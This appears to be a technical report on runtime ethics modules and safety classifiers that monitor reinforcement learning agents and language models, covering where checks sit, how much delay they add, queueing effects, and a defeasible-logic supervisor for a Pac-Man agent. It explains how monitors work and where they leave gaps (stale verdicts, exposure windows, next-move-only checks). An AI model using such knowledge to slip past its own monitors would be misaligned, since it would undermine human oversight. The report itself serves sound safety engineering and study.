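# Ethics modules that monitor reinforcement learning agents and language models in real time: feasibility and delay

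## What an ethics module is and where it sits in a running system

An ethics module is a software component that compares what a learned system is about to do or say with a set of norms, and can allow, change or stop it. A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that holds under stated conditions. For example, a care robot may share a patient's medical data only if the patient has agreed. The learned system may be a robot that learned its behaviour by trial and error, or a language model that answers questions in a chat window. The module is separate from that system and checks it while it runs. Checking takes time, which is limited when a robot is moving or a person is waiting for an answer. The length of the delay depends on the kind of system being checked and on when the module steps in.

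### Reinforcement learning agents and language models

A reinforcement learning agent learns from a numerical score. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is always in some *state* (its position, its battery level, the dirt under its sensors) and has several possible *actions*, such as driving forward, turning or going back to the dock. Each action brings a *reward*, a number set by the designers, such as plus one for collecting dirt or minus ten for hitting a chair leg. The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state, and training adjusts it to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, write this goal as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of an action is the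 same sum, estimated on the assumption that the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Going back to the dock collects no dirt, but it may have the highest value when the battery is nearly flat. Many agents take the possible action with the highest value, so if an ethics module blocks that action, the agent can take the one with the next highest value.

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It has learned from large amounts of text which token is likely to come next. When someone asks for a pancake recipe, the model first reads the whole request, the *prompt*, and then writes the answer one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and on everything written so far. Providers price reading and writing separately. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per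 million tokens written. Writing one token at a time matters for an ethics module because the start of an answer may already be on the user's screen before the rest exists.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla et al., 2026) describes reinforcement learning agents and language models with the same two steps. The system updates an internal state from what it observes, and its policy turns that state into an action. The internal state may hold learned values in a reinforcement learning agent, or the conversation so far in a language model. The action can be a movement, a phone call or the next stretch of text. An ethics module that handles observations and proposed actions can therefore, in principle, work with either kind of system.

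### Input, verdict and independence

An ethics module takes in a description of the situation, the norms, and either one proposed action or a list of candidates. It can then allow the action, block it, replace it, or rank the candidates. In GRACE, an architecture that Jahn and colleagues propose, a component called the Guard allows or blocks each action. After a block, the Guard can suggest alternatives or prompt the agent to decide again. Ranking helps when no permitted action remains. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues describe a module they built for an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man under a ban on eating ghosts. If every available move breaks a norm, the module scores each move by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and selects the move with the highest score.

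The module also produces its verdict independently of the learned policy. It may well be a neural network with errors of its own, but retraining the policy does not change it.

An alternative to a separate module is to train the norms into the policy, by taking away reward for forbidden acts or by showing a language model examples of acceptable answers. Neufeld and colleagues object that penalties don't guarantee compliance, that a trained policy cannot show why an action complies, and that even a small change in the norms requires retraining from scratch. Jahn and colleagues add that people affected by a decision have nothing definite to contest, and that an inspector has to test the entire policy because no separable part holds the norms. With a separate module, an auditor can examine the norms directly, and an operator can change them without changing the policy. Anthropic uses this flexibility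 in its commercial models. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, the one open to all users, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards around it.

The argument is strongest for written rules. An operator can replace a neural classifier without retraining the main model, but nobody can read the classifier's norms from its weights, and changing the policy may require retraining the classifier.

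Some researchers also object to separating the ethics module from the agent. Ghasemi and Crowley find rule modules brittle because someone must write down the principles in advance, and the modules cope badly with ambiguous or changing circumstances. They would rather train the agent to have stable dispositions, such as honesty or restraint, that persist when the incentives change. Their proposed architecture still starts with a hard filter for non-negotiable constraints. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, raise more practical objections. A separate classifier needs its own computing resources, makes an open model harder to share, and gives no protection once a user deletes it. They therefore also "baked in" safety by using a classifier to rewrite the training examples, so that the chatbot itself learned to give safe replies. The two methods are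 easy to combine. BlenderBot 3, a later chatbot, ran with a classifier on top, which *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) calls "a second line of defense".

### Four places for a check

A module can act before the input reaches the learned system, between a proposed action and its execution, alongside the system while it acts or writes, or after release. Later checks can use more information but can prevent less.

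*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) sets out nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, when a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot has to explain why the patient cannot eat now. If the patient's glucose is low, the robot instead gives a snack that the diet allows and informs the nurse. Suppose a learned policy drives the robot and a patient asks for a biscuit at three in the afternoon.

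A module placed before the policy's input receives the request, the time and the glucose reading from the patient's smartwatch first. If the glucose is normal, the module removes "hand over food" from the list of possible actions, and the policy chooses among the rest. Neufeld and colleagues put their Pac-Man module at this point. A shield can also work there, removing forbidden actions that engineers have usually computed in advance.

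When the module sits between proposal and execution, the policy has already chosen the biscuit, and the module tests that one act before the arm moves. It replaces the biscuit with the explanation or, if the patient's glucose is low, with the approved snack and a message to the nurse. Some modules, called consequence engines, simulate what the act would lead to before they approve it. A check that runs during the action keeps reading the sensors as the robot crosses the room, and halts the delivery if the patient has fallen asleep. After the action, only the log is left to check. A nurse who reads it that evening may find that the robot refused a patient with low glucose, which can lead to a better rule but comes too late to help the patient who asked at three o'clock.

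Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a laptop with a forgotten password. A classifier reads the question before it reaches the model. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, separate AI systems did this. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told of the switch. Anthropic had tuned these classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would sometimes flag harmless questions. The laptop question may be one of them.

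If the module checks answers before release, the user sees nothing until the chatbot has written its whole answer and a classifier has either passed it or replaced it with a stock reply. A streaming guard judges the text as the tokens are generated. It can cut the answer off when advice on recovering a password turns into instructions for breaking into other people's computers, although the user may already have read the first half. Stored conversations can also be reviewed after release. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests, which a check on any single message could miss. Services often run checks at several of these points. For example, OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists prompts, completions and uploads among the things the company's automated tools examine.

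### Harm policies and moral norms

Most filters around commercial language models enforce a harm policy, which lists content or uses that the provider does not want. The filter on Microsoft's Azure service uses four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels from safe to high. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation", the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Such a list can include security and commercial concerns as well as moral ones. The classifier detects what is on the list but does not weigh one duty against another.

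Machine ethics, the study of how artificial agents might act ethically, has mostly focused on weighing circumstances to decide which act is right. The care robot's rules have the form "if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁, in which case O₁, unless C₂, in which case O₂", where each C is a condition and each O an obligation. An exception takes effect only when its own condition and all earlier ones hold. At mealtimes, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. If the patient is asleep, it wakes the patient gently. If the patient is in the dreaming (REM) stage of sleep, it leaves the patient alone and informs the nurse, and if there is also a risk of dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse. Lists of unwanted content don't cover this case, because nothing in it is harmful in itself and the right act depends on the circumstances.

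The same kind of problem arises with language models. Jahn and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot, though they are careful not to recommend one. A patient tells it that they are going to the park to self-harm. One norm protects the patient's location as private data. A human adviser then adds a higher-priority norm requiring the chatbot to report a foreseeable risk of harm. When the patient also asks the chatbot not to intervene, reporting the danger conflicts with following the patient's wish, and the norms do not rank either option above the other. The module passes both options to the chatbot's own policy, which has to choose. A self-harm classifier would presumably flag the message at once, without any check on confidentiality.

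This report counts both harm filters and norm reasoners as ethics modules. A harm filter enforces a list of unwanted content or uses, while a norm reasoner works out obligations and their exceptions. The two may use identical machinery. Jahn and colleagues note that their Guard can turn into an ordinary shield whose constraints happen to come from moral considerations. The difference matters when measuring quality, because a high score at spotting violent text is not evidence of good judgement about conflicting duties.

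### Origins

Military robotics produced a concrete design for a separate moral check on a machine's actions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and, as Communications of the ACM reported, received $300,000 over three years. The abstract of his first long report, reprinted in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), lists suppressing unethical behaviour separately from designing behaviour with ethical constraints built in. The suppression is done by the *ethical governor*, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a "bolt-on component" between the robot's controller and its actuators. Each time the controller proposes lethal force, the governor turns sensor and mission data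 into logical statements, such as that the target is near a cultural landmark. It then stops the attack if any prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement applies, or if no obligation to engage does. Otherwise, it searches for the weapon and release position that would hit the target with the least collateral damage, and it withholds fire if no option is proportionate. In one simulated mission, a drone came upon enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor suppressed the strike because a cemetery counts as cultural property.

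The design assumes, as Arkin and colleagues state, that the robot can tell legitimate targets from others and estimate its own certainty. They consider this beyond the state of the art in most situations. If the governor receives a wrong description of the scene, it will apply its rules to that description. The group still thought the design suitable for homes and hospitals, and Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, applied it to a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers deal with each other.

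Developers added classifiers to language models because chatbots trained on internet conversations had learned to repeat the insults in them. By 2020 Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI were already calling a separate classifier a classic remedy. Their own version checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either looked unsafe, the system gave a stock answer or changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. To make the classifier more robust, they trained it on more than 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to goad chatbots into offensive replies. OpenAI's early filter for its GPT-3 model sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, and leaned towards caution, according to Giada's thread on the company's forum, *How does the content filter work?* *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes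 OpenAI's next classifier, which had finer categories and was trained to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. All of these classifiers were built to filter harm, and Xu and colleagues had already identified their main weakness, which is that they can spoil the conversation by flagging too many innocent remarks or let abuse through by flagging too little.

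## How much delay a system can bear

A robot that corrects its balance a thousand times a second has much less time for an ethics module than a chatbot that answers after two seconds. The robot's limit depends on how often it has to act, and the chatbot's on how long a person will wait. Both systems already use part of that time for their own work.

### Robots and vehicles

A controller that updates *f* times a second has 1/*f* seconds for each update. In that time it has to read the sensors, run the policy, finish any check and send a command to the motors. At 50 updates a second (50 hertz, or Hz), each update has 20 milliseconds (ms), and a check can use only the time left over from the other steps.

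Many robots run several control loops at different speeds. Figure's *Helix* describes a humanoid robot in which a large vision-language model interprets the scene and the user's instructions at 7–9 Hz, while a much smaller network moves the upper body at 200 Hz. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a 1,000 Hz loop for balance and contact. The time between updates is therefore 110–145 ms in the slow loop, 5 ms in the middle one and 1 ms in the fastest. A 40 ms check could keep up only with the slow loop. That loop handles goals such as carrying bowls to a counter, and many norms concern such goals, but a limit on how hard the robot may grip someone's arm belongs in the faster loops.

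Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Leap-VLA* that, for robots that handle objects, the meaning of a scene, such as which objects are present and what the task requires, changes about once a second, while reactive control needs to run at 20–50 Hz. If that is right, an ethics module doesn't need to recheck a norm about the scene for every motor command. The estimate may not hold on a street, where a child can run into the road in less than a second.

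Driving planners fall between these speeds. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that reasons in words before it steers, needed 717 ms for each camera frame, or 1.4 updates a second. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this far too slow for safe driving and cut the time to 151 ms. At 50 km/h, a car travels about ten metres in 717 ms and two metres in 151 ms. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes 2–3 updates a second as too few for a planner that has to react to traffic, and reaches 10.

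*GridDriver* (2026) also works with sensor data at 10 Hz. Its planning step takes 32.7 ms of each 100 ms cycle, so a short ethics check might fit. Writing an explanation takes 153 ms on average, which is longer than a cycle, so the system sends out the plan first and writes the explanation over the next few frames. An ethics module could explain its verdict in the same way, but the car would already be following the plan.

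### Typed and spoken conversation

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) restates three rough thresholds from research on older computer systems. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second preserves the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. The first threshold varies between people. In a computer mouse experiment by Forch and colleagues, as reported by the Web Performance Calendar, participants began to notice delays at between 34 and 137 ms, with a mean of 65 ms.

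Users of language models tolerate much longer waits. Tan and colleagues gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chatbot whose answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not change how people used the chatbot, and those who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful. Many participants took a pause as a sign of deliberation, though long pauses frustrated some.

People who choose their own questions do react to waiting. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a French government site where visitors compare two chatbots. Doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Half the visitors waited 26 seconds or more for the slower of the two answers, so neither study shows much about the effect of an extra fraction of a second.

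Speech allows less time. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the usual gap between speakers at about 200 ms. Listeners do not perceive a gap shorter than 120 ms, and after 600 or 700 ms they begin to expect a refusal or some other difficulty. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) found that the average gap in each of ten languages was within 250 ms of the overall mean. A later estimate of the gap from 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, is only 59 ms.

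Voice assistants are much slower than this. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts a reply as late only once it takes 2.75 seconds, or 4 seconds if the agent has to use a tool such as a booking system. In an experiment with animated characters, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that 31 of 54 participants liked the agents with a 1.5-second delay best, and 33 disliked those with a 6.5-second delay. Much of the wait comes from steps outside the language model. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) adds up the time to detect that the caller has stopped speaking, finish the transcript, produce the first piece of the answer, turn it into speech and play it. A blocking check would add its own delay to this total.

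Engineers who run language models use two measures. Time to first token is how long the user waits before an answer begins, and time per output token is the average interval between tokens after that. MLCommons (2026), which runs the MLPerf Inference benchmark for AI hardware, sets these limits for two large open models:

| Model and scenario | Time to first token | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|
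| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 2.0 s | 15 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 3.0 s | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2.0 s | 80 ms |

The limits apply at the 99th percentile, so all but the slowest 1% of requests have to meet them. They are rules for comparing machines, and a service that exceeds them may still satisfy its users, but they show where a module has time to run. A 40 ms check on the prompt uses 2% of a two-second allowance, whereas 40 ms on every token is more than twice the interactive limit.

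### The delay from each arrangement

A *blocking check* has to finish before the action or text goes out, so a check that takes time *C* adds *C* to the delay. If the system runs *n* such checks one after another, they add *nC*.

A *parallel check* runs while the system continues its own work, and the system holds back the result until the verdict arrives. If the check takes time *C* and the work takes time *W*, the check adds a delay of max(0, *C* − *W*), which is zero if the check finishes first. A check on a user's prompt can run while the model reads the prompt. A check on a proposed action has less to overlap with because it cannot start until the policy has chosen the action, so it can only run alongside work done after that, such as carrying out earlier commands.

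The formula also assumes that the check does not slow other computation running at the same time. In the robot system that Yang and colleagues built, a slow model and a fast one take turns on the same graphics processor. If an action is requested when the slow model is due to run, the request has to wait for both models. An ethics module that shares a processor with the policy could delay actions in the same way.

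*After-the-fact review* adds no delay before release, but it leaves an exposure window, which lasts from release until someone or something acts on the verdict. An operator can often reverse a wrong bank transfer within that window, but cannot take back a message once a user has read it.

### The same 40 ms check in a robot and a chatbot

The numbers in these two examples are invented. A robot arm runs on a 20 ms cycle. The sensors take 3 ms, the policy 8 ms and the command to the motors 2 ms, which leaves 7 ms for an ethics check. A blocking check of 40 ms stretches the cycle to 53 ms, and the robot drops from 50 updates a second to fewer than 19.

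The designers could run the checks on separate processors, with two under way at any moment. The arm would again receive a command every 20 ms, but each command would use sensor readings that are 53 ms old instead of 13.

They could also let the policy plan ten commands at a time, which cover 200 ms. The module then checks the next batch while the arm carries out the current one, and since 40 ms is less than 200 ms, the arm never pauses. However, by the time the arm carries out the last command in a batch, the readings behind that command are more than 230 ms old. Yang and colleagues' robot plans ahead in a similar way. Each plan has 20 commands, and the robot normally carries out ten before a new plan replaces the rest.

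Now take a chatbot that produces its first token after 500 ms and another every 10 ms, for an answer of 300 tokens. The same check can go in several places:

| Arrangement | First text on screen | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 500 ms | 3,490 ms |
| Check the prompt before the model starts | 540 ms | 3,530 ms |
| Check the prompt while the model reads it | 500 ms | 3,490 ms |
| Pause to check every token | 540 ms | 15,490 ms |
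| Pause to check every 30 tokens | 830 ms | 3,890 ms |
| Check every 30 tokens while writing continues | 830 ms | 3,530 ms |
| Check the finished answer before showing it | 3,530 ms | 3,530 ms |
| Review the answer after showing it | 500 ms | 3,490 ms |

Checking every token adds twelve seconds to the time it takes to complete an answer. Checking only the finished answer adds 40 ms, but the user looks at an empty screen for three seconds longer. If the system displays the answer as it is generated and checks it afterwards, the first words are on the screen for about three seconds before the check finishes.

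Holding back an answer may also make it seem worse. The site that Chen and colleagues studied sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of word by word. Texts that appeared both ways won 57% of their decisive votes when shown gradually and 29% when shown all at once. A service that checks whole answers could release the approved text gradually, but the user would then wait even longer for the full answer.

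### When the situation changes before the action

The world keeps changing while a real robot observes a state, computes an action and applies it, although textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the world stands still while the agent decides. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) writes the delay as the sum of the times taken to observe, compute and apply. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes that only the total matters for the agent's decision. A 40 ms ethics check therefore affects the policy in the same way as camera images that arrive 40 ms late.

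Delay can also make the module's verdict out of date. The policy chooses an action and the module approves it for one state, but the motors carry it out in a later one. Suppose a norm forbids the arm in the invented example from moving while a person's hand is within 10 cm. The module approves a movement because the sensors find the hand 12 cm away. If the hand is approaching at one metre a second, it covers about 5 cm in the 53 ms before the arm starts. By then it is about 7 cm away, so the movement breaks the norm.

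A designer can widen the forbidden zone by the distance a hand might travel during the delay, here from 10 to a little over 15 cm, but the module would then stop the arm unnecessarily more often. The designer could instead add a very quick second test just before the arm moves. Some researchers compute shields that account for delayed observations from the start.

Producing actions more often does not remove the delay between observation and action. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes neural networks whose layers compute in parallel, each on a different observation. This lets the network produce actions more often, but if it has *N* layers and each takes time δ, every action still depends on an observation *N*δ old. The same applies to the robot arm with two overlapping checks.

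Delay can also make an agent worse at its ordinary task, even if the module never blocks anything. Yang and colleagues measured a related effect in simulated object handling. Their robot model succeeded in 97.5% of trials when it updated its interpretation of the scene every 0.2 seconds, but in only 61.4% when they slowed the updates to one every two seconds without changing the training. Training on examples with similar delays raised success to 91.8%, and further changes, including telling the model how old its information was, raised it to 95.5%. A 40 ms ethics check is much shorter and would delay the action rather than the scene updates, so the size of the loss may differ. Still, an operator who adds a module to a finished agent should expect to test the agent again and perhaps retrain it.

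Several methods prepare an agent for delay. Figure trains the two Helix networks with the same time offset between their inputs as they will have on the robot. *RT-HCP* (2025) changes the state description and the set of actions to allow for robots that need several control steps to compute one action. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) proves that an agent planning *k* actions at a time and learning from observations *d* steps old loses at most ω/(1 − γ^(k−d)) in value compared with the best such agent without delay. Here ω measures how much the delay lowers even an ideal planner's performance, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The guarantee weakens as *d* approaches *k*, because the denominator approaches zero.

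All of these methods protect the agent's performance, but they do not show whether the module's approval still holds. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a navigation robot, whose fast planner runs at 5–20 Hz while a vision-language model gives advice one to two seconds late. The robot gives the advice less weight as it ages. This makes sense for a suggested route but is risky for a prohibition, which may be just as valid two seconds later.

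### Slow cases and queues

An average delay of 40 ms can include many checks that take 20 ms and a few that take half a second. If a robot needs 50 verdicts a second and 1% of them miss the deadline, it gets 30 late verdicts a minute, and its designers have to decide what it does each time. If a chatbot stops for ten checks per answer, each with an independent 1% chance of being slow, almost 10% of answers contain at least one slow check. Engineers therefore report *tail latency*, usually the 95th or 99th percentile. Users also seem to react to the tail. In Chen and colleagues' data, nearly all the lost follow-up questions came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

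Queues cause many of the slow cases. The simplest formula, which *Mind the Delay* (2026) uses as a special case for language model servers, describes one server that handles requests in order of arrival. If requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the server can complete μ of them a second, the average wait before a request starts is

ρ/(μ − λ), where ρ = λ/μ is the share of capacity in use.

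A module whose check takes 40 ms on average can complete 25 checks a second. At 12.5 requests a second, half its capacity, a request waits an average of 40 ms before its check starts, for an average total of 80 ms. The average wait rises to 160 ms at 20 requests a second and to 960 ms at 24, where the average total reaches a full second. At 20 requests a second, the average total is 200 ms, but the 99th percentile is about 920 ms.

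The formula assumes that the checks vary a good deal in length. If every check took exactly 40 ms, the average wait would be half as long. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) uses a version that works for any mix of lengths. Real servers also process many requests together, which shortens the queue but slows each request. When *Mind the Delay* accounted for this, its predictions agreed well with delays measured on a small language model.

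Measurements show the same steep rise in delay near full capacity. In one test in *LLMRunner* (2026), response times started at around a second and climbed sharply once the load passed 53 requests a second. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) compared vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, on the same hardware. Near full load, their capacities differed by only 4.6%, but the median time to first token was 12.3 times as long with vLLM. vLLM was completing slightly fewer requests than were arriving, so its queue kept growing throughout the test.

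Even when vLLM and SGLang completed requests at the same rate, the 95th-percentile delay was 2.4 to 6.4 times as long with vLLM. Anwar and Keshvadi think the order in which the programs handle requests may explain this. vLLM takes requests as they arrive, while SGLang starts with those whose text it has already partly processed. A published delay for a language-model guard therefore means little without the load and the software used to run the guard.

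Distance also adds to the delay. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, notes that delay measured at the user's end includes the network journey in both directions, which a measurement at the server leaves out. If a check takes 5 ms in a data centre and the journey takes 30 ms each way, the system waits 65 ms for the result.

The first request after a quiet period can be much slower if the operator has shut down the idle module to save money. The machine then has to load the model before it can check anything, which engineers call a *cold start*. Anwar and Keshvadi avoided this by keeping one copy of each program running throughout their tests, with the model stored on a nearby disk. Their cloud provider still took back the machine twice, and a replacement took up to 20 minutes to appear. An average over a busy afternoon would not include such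 a delay.

### Computing cost and delay

*Compute overhead* is the extra computation a module uses, as a share of the monitored system's own. Overhead and delay can change independently. Checking a prompt before the model reads it takes as much computation as checking it while the model reads, but only the earlier check makes the user wait. In the chatbot example, a guard that rereads the answer from the beginning after every 30 tokens processes 1,650 tokens, five and a half times as many as a guard that reads the finished answer once. If each check still takes 40 ms and runs while the model writes, both guards finish at 3,530 ms, but the guard that rereads lets the user start reading 2.7 seconds earlier.

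The opposite also happens. A simple rule check on a distant server uses almost no computation and can still add a noticeable delay.

Yang and colleagues measured both the robot's wait and the computing time per request on one system. When the large model had to interpret the scene before every action request, the robot waited 73.9 ms. When the system reused an earlier interpretation and ran the large model in the background, once for every four requests, the wait fell by 64%, to 26.7 ms. Average computing time per request fell by only 48%, to 38.5 ms, because the large model still had to run.

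On shared machines, extra computation can delay everyone's requests. Suppose a chatbot's servers are running at 80% of capacity and a parallel check on the same machines raises the load to 88%. By the simple queueing formula, the average wait rises from 4 times the time needed to process a request to 7.3 times. A check that adds no delay in a test with one user can therefore slow down every conversation at the busiest time of day.

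## Rule engines that reason about norms at every step

At each step, a rule engine works out an agent's obligations from the current situation and a written list of norms. It can log which norm ruled out which action. All of this reasoning has to fit into the time available for the step. Two research groups have built and timed such engines. The Normative Supervisor filters the moves of a Pac-Man agent, and SLEEC@run.time applies the care robot's rules on diet, exercise and privacy.

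### Defeasible deontic logic

New facts can change which duties apply. A rule against sharing medical data no longer applies once the patient agrees, and breaking one norm can create a new duty. In ordinary logic, new facts never overturn a proved conclusion, but *defeasible* logics allow this. *Deontic* logics add an operator for obligation, so that O(p) means "p is obligatory" and O(not p) means "p is forbidden". *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic that combines the two, together with SPINdle, a theorem prover that derives conclusions in it.

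A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules about what counts as what, rules about what the agent ought to do, and a ranking that settles conflicts between rules. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless there is a reason to the contrary. A defeater (⇝) establishes nothing by itself but can block another rule, which is how the logic expresses an explicit permission. A care robot's norm on medical data might look like this in simplified form:

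- r1: someone requests the data ⇒ O(not share)
- r2: the patient consents ⇝ share
- r3: there is an emergency ⇒ O(share), with r3 ranked above r1

If the only fact is a request, r1 forbids sharing. If the patient has also consented, r2 blocks r1, and the robot may share the data but doesn't have to. In an emergency, r3 makes sharing obligatory.

To derive O(p), the prover searches for a strict or defeasible rule that leads to O(p) and whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule for the opposite conclusion. Each of those must either have an unmet condition or be outranked by a rule for p whose conditions hold. If r3 did not outrank r1, the prover would derive neither obligation in an emergency.

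### One step of vegan Pac-Man

The game takes place in a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. A food pellet is worth 10 points, clearing the maze earns another 500, and each move subtracts one point. After Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts.

At each step, the game sends the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the list of possible moves. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, at (2,5). The supervisor turns this information into facts and adds the rules that matter in this state:

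- Pac-Man is at (2,3) and the ghost is at (2,5) → the ghost is in range to the north
- in all circumstances ⇒ O(not eat the ghost)
- the ghost is scared, the ghost is in range to the north, O(not eat the ghost) ⇒ O(not go north)

A ghost is in range if it is in or next to the cell that Pac-Man would enter, because Pac-Man and the ghost could move into the same cell at once. Here, going north counts as eating the ghost, so the ban on eating becomes a ban on going north. The prover applies the three rules in turn and derives O(not go north). No rule forbids going east, south or west, or standing still, so the supervisor passes those four moves to the policy.

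Suppose the policy values going north at 180, because of the 200 points for a ghost, going east at 25, and the other moves lower. Pac-Man would go north without the supervisor but goes east with it. The check is cautious, since the ghost might have moved away and going north might have been harmless.

Rules under which one act counts as another also make it possible to use more abstract norms. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) replaced the ban on eating ghosts with a duty to be benevolent, and added rules that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a ghost counts as eating a person. The agent behaved exactly as before, but an inspector could now trace a forbidden move back to the duty of benevolence.

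### When every move breaks a norm

Sometimes Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side, and every move, including standing still, could lead him to eat one. The supervisor then runs the prover again for each possible move, adding the assumption that the move is obligatory. This assumption defeats any rule that conflicts with it. SPINdle's log lists which rules applied and which were defeated, and the supervisor scores the move by the difference between the two counts. In the corridor, all the moves score the same, so the policy chooses among them.

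An extra norm can break such a tie. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Logicians call this a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, because it takes effect only when the agent violates another duty. In one recorded position, the supervisor had returned all three available moves as equally bad, but with the new norm it returned only "stop".

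Many shields use temporal logic, which describes permitted sequences of states and has trouble with duties that apply only when another rule is broken. An example is a Pac-Man agent that must not eat ghosts but must stand still if it does eat one. If the specification demands full compliance, no permitted sequence includes eating a ghost, so the second rule has no effect. If the specification drops the ban to make room for the second rule, Pac-Man may eat any number of ghosts while standing still.

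A weakness of the supervisor's score is that it depends on how the designer writes the norms. Neufeld gave the blue ghost more protection by adding a second rule against eating it. Over 1,000 games, the agent then ate about 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones. This effect is useful when the designer intends it, but a designer who happens to split a minor norm into three rules could make it outweigh a serious norm written as one.

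Neufeld could not prove that this method always finds the action with the fewest violations, and so built a second version that is guaranteed to do so. It assumes each action in turn and looks for obligations that would then be unmet. Unlike the original, it can also handle a duty that several different actions would fulfil.

Neufeld tested the action-by-action version on a simulated merchant that has to cross a forest with bandits. The norms forbid entering dangerous areas and, if bandits attack, require the merchant to negotiate by giving up its goods. The merchant entered the one dangerous area it could not avoid, gave up its goods there, and later took a safe route around another.

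### Compliance and success in the game

Neufeld and colleagues ran 1,000 games under each set of norms. They used a "hungry" policy, which had learned to chase scared ghosts, and a "safe" policy, which had learned to avoid all ghosts.

| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry, vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
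| Safe, no supervisor | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Safe, vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
| Hungry, vegan, no power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Hungry, vegan, no entry to areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

With the supervisor, the hungry agent ate more than 97% fewer ghosts and won almost the same share of games. Its score fell mostly because it earned fewer points for eating ghosts. Training can achieve a similar result for a norm this simple. Noothigattu and colleagues had trained a Pac-Man agent to follow the same ban, and over 100 games it averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten per game and a score of 1,268.5.

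In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues reported that the supervised hungry agent ate no ghosts in 100 games. In the later run of 1,000 games, it ate about 43. Neufeld and colleagues proved that under the vegan norm, Pac-Man has no permitted move only when it is trapped between two scared ghosts or stuck in a dead end with one in front of it. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it cannot keep the agent out of these positions.

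The last two rows of the table show attempts to prevent the problem by forbidding power pellets, so that the ghosts never become scared. Pac-Man could still win without eating a power pellet, but it rarely did. The policy had been trained without the norm and kept steering towards the pellets. When the supervisor blocked that move, the policy's next-best move was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay there until a ghost ate it. In the stricter version, the forbidden areas also contained ordinary food, which made winning impossible.

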